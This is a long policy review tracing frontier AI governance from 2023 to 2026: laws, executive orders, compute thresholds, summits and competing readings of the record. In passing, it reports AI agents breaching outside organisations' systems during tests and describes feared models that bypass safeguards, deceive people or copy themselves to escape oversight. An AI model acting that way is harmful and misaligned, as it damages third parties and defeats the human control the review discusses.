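# The trajectory of frontier AI policy from 2023 to 2026

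## What frontier AI policy is, and what happened between 2023 and 2026

Frontier AI policy is the set of laws, orders, agreements and public pledges through which governments try to manage the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. In late 2026 these companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions, without a separate system for each. Frontier rules therefore apply to the model and its developer before anyone knows all the ways people will use it, whereas most other AI rules apply to a particular use, such as credit scoring or face recognition.

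Frontier AI policy took shape in 2023. That November, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, and within three years the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that cover frontier developers. The US federal government was less consistent, issuing a presidential order in 2023 and revoking it in 2025. The lawyer Jonathan Tam writes in *United States* that the federal approach in late 2026 still rests largely on voluntary, industry-led safeguards.

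### Why governments singled out these models in 2023

Britain shows how abrupt the change was. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged many of the hopes and fears about AI to be "out of kilter with reality". In July 2022 the government told its regulators to focus on high risks rather than hypothetical ones, and to regulate the use of AI but not the technology itself. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this history and dates the break to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made people doubt that light rules on use would be enough. Within a year the government had set up a body to test advanced models and had called the Bletchley summit, though it still declined to regulate how companies develop those models.

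OpenAI followed ChatGPT with a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of anything more powerful for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Ministers found this warning harder to ignore from the people selling AI than from philosophers.

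The phrase "frontier AI regulation" came into wide use in July 2023 with the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). The paper applied the term "frontier" to foundation models (models that learn from very broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Its examples were helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control. According to the paper, models on the market in mid-2023 did not yet appear to have such capabilities, but rules should be in place before anyone had proof.

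"Frontier AI Regulation" gives three reasons for treating frontier models separately. Dangerous abilities can emerge in training without the developer predicting or noticing them. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent people from misusing it. Models also spread quickly, so safeguards on one copy do little about the others. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, yet the paper calls self-regulation a useful first step that is unlikely to be enough.

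The paper conceded that its definition was too loose for a statute. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, identifies one cause of the problem. A definition based on risk drifts away from the ordinary meaning of "frontier", because over the years it comes to include models far behind the state of the art. A definition based on rank has the opposite defect, because it drops last year's dangerous model even though that model is still just as dangerous.

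### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

A declaration is a text that governments sign together, usually at a summit. It cannot be enforced in court, and its value lies mostly in who signs it. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park was the first major one on AI safety that both the United States and China signed.

A voluntary commitment is a public pledge that no law enforces. Companies have often pledged to publish a safety framework, a document in which a developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and explains what it will do if it finds them. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the White House accord of September 2026 as voluntary and centred on measures such as internal and external safety audits. The White House has since given developers until 31 December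 2026 to hire the external auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), but the accord still has no statute behind it.

An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies. It can also bind companies where Congress has already granted a suitable power. President Biden's order of October 2023 used such a power to make developers tell the government about their largest training runs. But the next president can cancel an order with a signature. Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025*, an annual survey from an Indian policy school, lists that disclosure duty among the things that ended when President Trump revoked the order.

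Testing agreements give government staff access to a model, usually through an institute, a public body that tests advanced models. The US institute was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Yadav's *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the last change followed a presidential order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so "super intelligence" in an official US title now covers ordinary AI. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the institute announced agreements in 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release. It is debatable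 whether such an agreement is stronger than an executive order. A company can decline to sign an agreement, whereas an agency cannot decline an order, but an agreement gives testers access to the model itself, which a reporting rule does not.

Disclosure laws make some of this compulsory by requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. California's, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's summary. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that all three laws include incident reporting, the duty to tell a public authority about serious failures or near misses. All three could be preempted, meaning that a federal rule would displace state laws on the same subject.

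The strongest policies give officials licensing or halting powers. Licensing requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model, while a halting power lets officials order a developer to stop releasing a model that needed no prior approval. The EU AI Act includes a halting power. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a call for the European Commission to use its full range of measures, from information requests and evaluations to market removal and fines. In the United States, Hashim and colleagues count three bills that would let the government block dangerous models, one of them through a full licensing regime, but none is law. The Congress that could take them up in January 2027 will have Democratic majorities. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put these at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44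 in the Senate.

### What a compute threshold measures

Lawmakers need a test that developers can use to determine whether a rule applies before a model's capabilities are known. Most have settled on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. Training consists of additions and multiplications on specialised chips, and the common thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 of these operations.

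Performing 10^26 operations takes ten times as much computing as performing 10^25. Suppose a developer owns 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible working rate for Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023. The cluster performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reaches 10^25 in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Reaching 10^26 would take about 290 days on the same cluster, or 29 days on 100,000 chips.

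A training run of 3 × 10^25 operations would take about 87 days on the original cluster. It exceeds the EU Act's threshold of 10^25, so regulators would presume that it produced a systemic-risk model, meaning a general-purpose model powerful enough to carry extra duties. Biden's order set its reporting threshold at 10^26, so the developer would not have had to report the run.

Computation is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a worse one over time as better methods and data let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the number of operations needed fell by a factor of three each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is below both thresholds. *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) calls for officials to adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve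 and to supplement it with tests of capability. The threshold can also capture models that pose no systemic risk, and a developer may contest the presumption by showing this, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

### Chronology

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, investigated the OpenAI case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). Anadolu Agency reported on the Anthropic case in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

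| Date | Where | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | US | Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 30 October 2023 | US | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | UK | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park; UK and US announce AI safety institutes |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea | AI Seoul Summit |
| 1 August 2024 | EU | AI Act enters into force |
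| 29 September 2024 | California | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill |
| 20 January 2025 | US | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France | AI Action Summit in Paris |
| 14 February 2025 | UK | AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | US | AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | AI Act duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
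| 29 September 2025 | California | Governor Newsom signs SB 53, a frontier AI transparency law |
| 11 December 2025 | US | President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws |
| February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit in New Delhi |
| June 2026 | US | Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models |
| 11–13 July 2026 | US | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
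| 27 July 2026 | EU | Digital Omnibus, which delays the Act's high-risk duties, enters into force |
| 30 July 2026 | US | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin |
| 29 September 2026 | US | President Trump and six companies sign the White House accord |
| By 12 October 2026 | US | CAISI becomes CAISSI |
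| 3 November 2026 | US | Democrats win both houses of Congress in the midterm elections |
| Early December 2026 | US | Members of Congress have put forward three bills with power to block models |

### Maturation, reversal and readiness

Maturation means that later rules keep earlier ones and add duties, legal force or government capacity. Reversal means that a government ends or weakens a rule, duty or capacity without replacing it with an equivalent. Readiness is a government's ability to learn about a dangerous model, judge it and stop it. This definition fairly closely follows what Anderljung and colleagues asked for in 2023, which was reporting to inform officials, safety standards for judging models, and enforcement to stop developers.

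Rules can mature while readiness falls, if models improve faster than officials' understanding of them. A government can also become readier without a new law, by hiring good testers and getting them access. Some events are hard to classify. A delayed duty is best treated as weakened until the new date arrives, and as only delayed if it then applies in full. A state law that follows a cancelled federal rule replaces it only to the extent that some public authority ends up with the same information or power. Renaming an office is neither a strengthening nor a weakening unless its work changes.

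Five observable signs help with the sorting. The simplest to check is legal force, which a rule gains when the consequence of breaking it changes from bad press to a fine. Public bodies can gain legal force too. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the US institute into law. The committee vote is a weak sign, but enactment would be a strong one because a later administration could not then close the office on its own.

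The scope of a rule is which developers and models it covers, and when. A rule that applies only at public release would not cover a model during months of internal use. Scope can also shrink while the duties stay the same. For example, raising a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would exempt every model in between.

Money and staff are close to what the Takshashila Institution scores as "state capacity to govern", its estimate of the funds, institutions and skilled people available to enforce the rules. The US institute gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent head in early November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Reorganisations are harder to score, such as the administration's plan in October to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House,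 reported in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics quoted by ABC News fear political interference with the findings, while others expect the institute to gain prominence and perhaps money.

How much access testers have depends on when they see a model and what they may do with it. The US institute could assess GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, without its developer's cooperation because the developer had released it for anyone to download. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists that assessment. The institute relies on voluntary agreements for access to the leading American companies' closed models. ABC News reports that it has stopped making its research public, so outsiders cannot tell how useful its access is.

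The use of legal powers is the sign most likely to give mixed evidence. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their safety incidents, which is an ordinary use of a legal power. The American example is odder, because the Commerce Department relied on export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models in June 2026. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) treats the move as a patch, stretching an old law to cover a new problem. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. The episode is some evidence of readiness, since Washington did stop a model, but very little evidence of maturation, because it left no rule for the next case.

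## Four readings of the period

Observers disagree about much of the record since 2023, including the suspension of Anthropic's models. Some think frontier policy matured, others that governments reversed course, others that policy swung with elections and incidents, and others that rules expanded but the models advanced faster. Each view has serious supporters, but most of them were writing about one country or one law, and several wrote in 2025, before AI agents broke into outside organisations.

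### Maturation

The case for maturation rests on continuity between early voluntary pledges and later rules. Seven companies made pledges at the White House in July 2023. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, has said the G7 code of conduct issued later that year drew heavily on those pledges. At the Seoul summit of 2024, sixteen companies promised to identify and manage the risks of their models. Many of the companies that now report on how they follow the G7 code were among the sixteen, according to Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. California then made publishing a safety framework a legal duty. Kraus and Rachovitsa both believe that policy has gone backwards, so neither had a reason to exaggerate the continuity.

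Statutes that descend from earlier pledges are a sign of maturing policy only if a pledge and a later statute with similar content are stages of a single rule, and only if disclosure was the right thing to legislate first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the second assumption. It argues that policymakers face an evidence dilemma, because acting early may lock in rules that do not work and waiting leaves people exposed. California's law, SB 53, eases the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own risk management but makes them disclose the reasoning behind it, and public bodies get some means of checking. If this works, each round of disclosures gives legislators information they lacked when they wrote the previous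 rule.

John Bailey reaches a similar view in the AEI report on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. He considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. Neither report judges whether three years of summits, orders and laws add up to progress. Ziosi and colleagues wrote a guide to carrying out laws like California's, and Bailey compared three state statutes. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency services office, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. The report's argument does not depend on where they work, though companies can easily accept an approach that begins with their own risk management.

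The wider claim has some support outside the three states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, withdrew a bill this year that would have made AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but he plans to bring it back (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In Congress, a Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It covers the same subjects for developers that train models above 10^26 operations. Lau and colleagues report that its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is adding disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. Ziosi and colleagues had listed recursive self-improvement among the problems California still has to deal with. Trahan's Republican co-author has not signed on to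 her changes, and neither chamber has passed the bill.

Copying is also weaker evidence than it looks. Few companies are at the frontier, and one that has written a safety framework for California can send much the same document to New York. A second state's law adds another enforcer and makes repeal harder, but officials may learn little from it. Illinois's audit requirement is better evidence because it adds a check by someone other than the developer.

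### Reversal

In August 2025 Kraus, a journalist, made the broadest case that policy had reversed. He began with a G7 statement on AI and prosperity that did not contain the word "safety", and argued that liberal democracies were pulling back in many places at once. Leading AI companies had signed a pledge at the 2024 Munich Security Conference to curb AI's risks to elections, but it expired at the end of that year and the 2025 conference produced no successor. NATO published a plan to put new technologies into service within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted some procurement risk to do so. The European Commission withdrew a draft directive on AI liability, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the rollout of the AI Act. Congress considered banning most state AI laws without replacing them with federal ones. The force of Kraus's case comes from bodies with different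 members and jobs moving the same way within about a year.

Kraus gives the Trump administration a large share of the blame for the retreat but points out that France had turned earlier, so the retreat would not necessarily end with President Trump. France had proposed bringing general-purpose models under the AI Act, and about eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for voluntary self-regulation. Between those two positions, ChatGPT was released and Mistral, a French start-up with a former French digital minister among its co-founders, rose to prominence. This reading assumes that governments go easy on an industry once they depend on it for growth, weapons or a place in the AI race. Kraus cites an estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%, which gives every other country a reason to fear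 falling further behind.

Much of Kraus's evidence concerns tone. Few of his examples meet the definition of reversal used here, since a prosperity statement that omits biological threats does not repeal any rule, and the liability directive was only a proposal. He could reply that declarations work by tone. No court enforces them, so leaders who stop mentioning a danger withdraw all they had offered. Kraus also listed counterexamples, including eighteen new California laws and continued joint testing by several institutes, but he judged them increasingly the exception.

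Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, made the narrower and in some ways stronger argument in November 2025 that ministers changed the British institute's subject when they renamed it. AI security protects systems against hostile outsiders, whereas AI safety covers the full range of harm, including unintended harm. She argues that an institute that stops studying a risk produces no evidence of it, which lets officials dismiss the risk as hypothetical. Britain's change of course mattered more than most because Britain had called the first summit, founded the first institute and launched the international scientific report on AI safety. In the United States, the federal standards agency told scientists who work with the American institute to drop "AI safety" and "responsible AI" from the skills expected of them.

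Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh attended the Paris summit and wrote about it in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published in 2025 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. He described a summit with so little room for risk that participants presented work on security threats and safety frameworks in hotels around the city. He saw deep fractures in international governance and did not expect the old agenda to recover within the summit series. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Washington would more readily accept separate talks confined to security risks from the most advanced models, and that a major international incident might make governments take the risks more seriously. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, also from RUSI, is pessimistic about the main summit too, but finds progress at the side events and in the early drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose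 models.

The trend Kraus described has held up less well than his warning. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws on 1 July 2025, six weeks before his article, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Seven weeks after the article, California enacted SB 53. But the aim behind the ban survived. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money.

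He warned that governments which stopped preparing would later have to act in a rush, without the institutions to do it well. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was extraordinarily good at finding flaws in software. Three days later the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve hastily called finance leaders together, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026). Later that month the main US cyber-defence agency still had no access to the model.

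Rachovitsa wrote that both institutes now dealt only with security, but that no longer describes the British one. In November 2026 it told Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed its uncertainty. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter. AI systems could escape control without any attacker, so the warning concerns safety by Rachovitsa's own definition. Her concern about harm to individuals is better supported. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, concluded in September 2026 that British regulators still could not test AI systems before release, and that the danger was particularly acute for minority communities.

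In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the kind of incident that Ó hÉigeartaigh had imagined. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, cited the attack while pressing for global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Burnham wants a G20 agreement in 2027. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). So the incident moved governments that already leaned towards cooperation, but it has not brought the American consent that Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped a narrow agenda would win. The EU AI Act, a large part of the earlier agenda, did survive, and he now chairs its Scientific Panel.

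### Swings with events

Other observers doubt that policy had a direction. They think officials loosen and tighten it in response to the latest shock, election or change of staff, and their main example is the United States in spring 2026. On 20 March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". By May it was considering a formal government review of new models before release. One journalist, quoted in The Week's commentary digest *AI*, called this change a "180".

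The order changed before Trump signed it. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) describes the draft he was to sign on 21 May. It would have let companies voluntarily share a model with the government for up to 90 days before release, and set up a clearinghouse to handle weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It included no penalties, licences or prior approval. The White House called off the ceremony after objections from Silicon Valley came in by phone in the hours before it. On 2 June, Trump signed an order with a clearinghouse and a voluntary window of up to 30 days. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) still describes this order as a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach.

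Ten days after the voluntary scheme began, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from its two newest models. The company switched the models off for every customer. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports Anthropic's account that officials had learned of a way around one model's safeguards, but that the flaw was too narrow to justify a recall. Hendrix saw "ad hoc and wild swings" and argued for more stable regulation. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling the crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

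Forecasts depend on why policy tightened. Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week, gives three reasons: Mythos had alarmed national security officials, other countries had begun to write their own rules, and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who championed light regulation as Trump's AI "czar", had lost that post in March. GZERO Media also cites voters who feared for their jobs and resented the cost of data centres. If the White House acted because of Mythos, then officials were learning from evidence about models, and the next alarming model should tighten policy again. If it acted because Sacks had left, another appointment could undo the change. However, Sacks still had influence after losing the post, since Lee lists him among the people who called before the cancelled ceremony.

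In *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributed the "vibe shift" to an apparent wish to take down Anthropic above all. If he is right, the June episode shows that Anthropic was out of favour but is weak evidence of how the government handles danger.

The pattern continued in the autumn. In late September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reported Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is", and within days Trump signed the accord on safety audits with six companies. Democrats then won both houses of Congress. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. If policy moves in swings, Washington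 should tighten it in 2027, although Crowell & Moring warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Some incoming committee leaders have also lobbied against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

Britain is a cleaner case of an event changing a leader's mind. AI seemed largely peripheral to Burnham when he took office. Then a cyberattack carried out with AI tools forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline, and the institute's letter arrived. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* collects the commentary, including one writer's complaint that it had taken him so long. He has since promised to chair a cabinet committee on AI, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces. But the law on frontier models has not changed. Labour's election manifesto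 promised binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models, and LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* complained in December 2025 that ministers had introduced no bill. A year later MPs were still asking for one.

California also fits this view poorly. SB 53 became law in September 2025, before Mythos and the break-ins, in a year when Washington was loosening its policy. Federal policy did not swing all the way back either. Trump's January 2025 order promised to remove barriers to American AI, but by September 2026 he was signing an accord with the industry on outside audits. The accord is not binding, and twenty months is too short to tell whether policy swings back and forth or only tightens.

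### Growth that falls behind

The most pessimistic observers accept much of the maturation story. They agree that rules are accumulating but say that models improve faster, so governments can do a year of real work and still end it with less control than they had at the start. Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, says that no country has an approach to AI that is fit for purpose. *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, a lawyers' commentary from Mondaq, reviews nearly three and a half years of British debate and finds it predictable that the technology would overtake the decisions.

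British MPs have called for stricter regulation of AI developers as models have advanced. In May 2024 a parliamentary committee wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release, according to a statement carried by Wired-Gov. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted a new regulator that could pause risky training and prohibit a release. The committee argued that protection has to keep pace with adoption, according to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, which lists ten gaps in current safeguards. In the two and a half years between these proposals, Parliament gave the institute no statutory powers.

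The open letter sent to the European Council in November 2026 is a clearer example, because the EU already has a law with fines. Its signatories include three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that systemic risk changed drastically during 2026, as models acquired dangerous hacking abilities and some attacked European computer systems. Their main complaint about the rules is that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

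Better models may also make a regulator's existing tools less effective, so that a testing team of the same size running the same tests would understand less each year. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at an institute that promotes independent audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports of the same problem. The British institute wrote in its letter to Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will suffice for much more capable systems.

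A government's capacity can grow while shrinking relative to AI models. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, told GZERO Media in April 2026 to expect Anthropic's models to double in power every four months, which would make them eight times as powerful after a year. If a government doubled its capacity every year, an ambitious rate for any public body, it would have four times its original capacity after two years. Relative to the models, however, its capacity would fall to a quarter of its original level after one year and a sixteenth after two. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has a unit for the "power" in McGuire's forecast.

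The British evidence supports this view less strongly than MPs suggest. Most of the ten gaps are missing powers, and a regulator that cannot demand access to a model would still lack that power if models stopped improving. No government had an institute in early 2023, so if governments were closer to keeping up then, it was because the models were weak. Bailey starts from the same premise about speed and argues for disclosure rules, which need less rewriting when the technology changes.

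### Where the four part

Some of the disagreement is about whether voluntary steps count. The argument for maturation depends on them counting, since pledges are its first stage. Kraus's argument does too, because he treats the lapse of a voluntary election pledge as a loss, which it could be only if the pledge had achieved something. MPs who want statutory powers give voluntary steps less weight, since a company can withdraw its cooperation at any time. People in the industry fought the May 2026 draft order even though it threatened no penalties, which suggests that they expected even a voluntary window to constrain them in practice. Voluntary access can also produce real knowledge. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, quoted by The Week, wrote in May that Anthropic had trusted only one government agency with Mythos, the British institute. But Anthropic chose the agency, and it left out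 the body responsible for American cyber defence.

Rachovitsa thinks that renaming an institute changes its function, because the words it uses determine whom it recruits and what they look for. Kraus allows that the British renaming might be largely a new label, but notes that the institute also dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. The two renamed institutes have since diverged for reasons other than their names. Britain's, which is much better funded, warned its prime minister about losing control of AI. The American institute declined to join the second and third rounds of joint testing by the international network of institutes, while Britain helped to lead both rounds. Funding and access seem to matter more than the name. Comparing what each institute measured before the change with what it measures now would settle whether its function changed.

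People who agree on most other things disagree about whether state law makes up for federal withdrawal. Fiefia defends the states' right to act and complains that a three-year preemption clause in one federal proposal would last a lifetime in AI. Yet Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, according to Keith, so even he does not claim that state law is enough. Ziosi and colleagues treat California's law as an experiment whose results can inform federal policy, not as a substitute for it. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wants one national standard and warns that a patchwork of state laws will cost small firms the most.

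The form of preemption matters to this dispute. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast explains that Trahan's revision of November 2026 instead sets a federal floor and lets stricter state laws survive. Under the original, a weak federal law could have kept the rules weak while still looking like maturation in a count of statutes passed. Under the revision, Congress could add to the states' rules without removing any. Until one of them passes, state officials hold new information about frontier developers, while federal officials have had to improvise the power to block a model nationwide.

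The last dispute is over whether to measure readiness in absolute terms or relative to the models. In absolute terms, most governments can do more than they could in early 2023, when none had an institute, and the case for maturation looks good. Relative to the models, they may be falling behind. The definition of readiness used here leans towards the relative measure, because what counts as dangerous, and how hard it is to judge, changes with the technology. But learning about a model, judging it and stopping it need not all get harder together. A duty to report incidents works about as well for a strong model as for a weak one, if the developer notices the incident. Judging a model gets harder if its behaviour becomes more difficult to interpret. Stopping one depends largely on timing. An official with the legal power can block a release, but some models cannot reliably be recalled once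 people have copied them, according to evidence to MPs summarised by SCL.

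## Whether the international summits built on one another

The argument that policy reversed relies heavily on the official texts governments signed at the four summits since 2023. The Seoul summit built on Bletchley. The Paris statement acknowledged both but focused on other subjects, and the New Delhi declaration does not mention any earlier summit. A few things that Bletchley started have continued outside the declarations, most importantly a scientific report, and since mid-2026 governments have taken up AI risks again in smaller groups.

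### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain convened the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to agree next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Nigeria, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about keeping models under control and in line with what people intend.

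The signatories committed to very little. They resolved to study the risks together, support an international research network, write their own policies as national circumstances allowed, and meet again in 2024. A good part of the text covered AI's benefits for health, education and poorer countries, so the summits dealt with opportunities as well as risks from the start.

On the second day of the first summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met in a smaller group with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to discuss government testing of new models. China was not included, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). So the split between a wide group that could agree on a statement and a smaller one that would discuss access to models goes back to that summit.

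Britain and South Korea planned the May 2024 Seoul summit to build on Bletchley's safety work and to discuss innovation and the sharing of AI's benefits, according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement the next day. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) reproduces both lists of signatories. China, Brazil and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but are on neither list, while Mexico and New Zealand signed at Seoul but not at Bletchley.

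The ministers were much more specific about danger than the Bletchley signatories. They said a model could pose "severe risks" if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to make or use chemical or biological weapons. It could also do so if it was able or inclined to escape human oversight, whether by bypassing safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers agreed to work with companies and academics to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. These thresholds would be based on danger, unlike the compute thresholds that legislators use.

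The Seoul summit made modest progress, adding more detail and a deadline but no legal force. It also produced the sixteen companies' pledges, and leaders agreed to link their new institutes in a network. But they declared safety, innovation and inclusivity to be "interrelated goals", so a later host could put innovation first and still claim to be continuing the series.

### Paris and the two refusals

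When France hosted the summit in February 2025, its name changed from "AI Safety" to "AI Action", and its closing statement dealt mainly with wider access to AI, open models, jobs, energy use and market concentration. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. China and India signed. Six of the 28 Bletchley countries are missing from the list: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye.

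The Paris statement contains one short paragraph on trust and safety. In it, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". They did not mention any other risk, such as weapons or loss of control. They also left out the thresholds that ministers at Seoul had promised by the Paris summit.

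The Paris summit did produce initiatives, but on different subjects from the earlier summits. Founding members launched a platform to support public-interest AI projects. The signatories agreed to a network of observatories on AI and work, and welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use. They also reaffirmed plans for a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel, both of which now exist.

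The British government said at the time that it agreed with much of the statement. It objected that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans.

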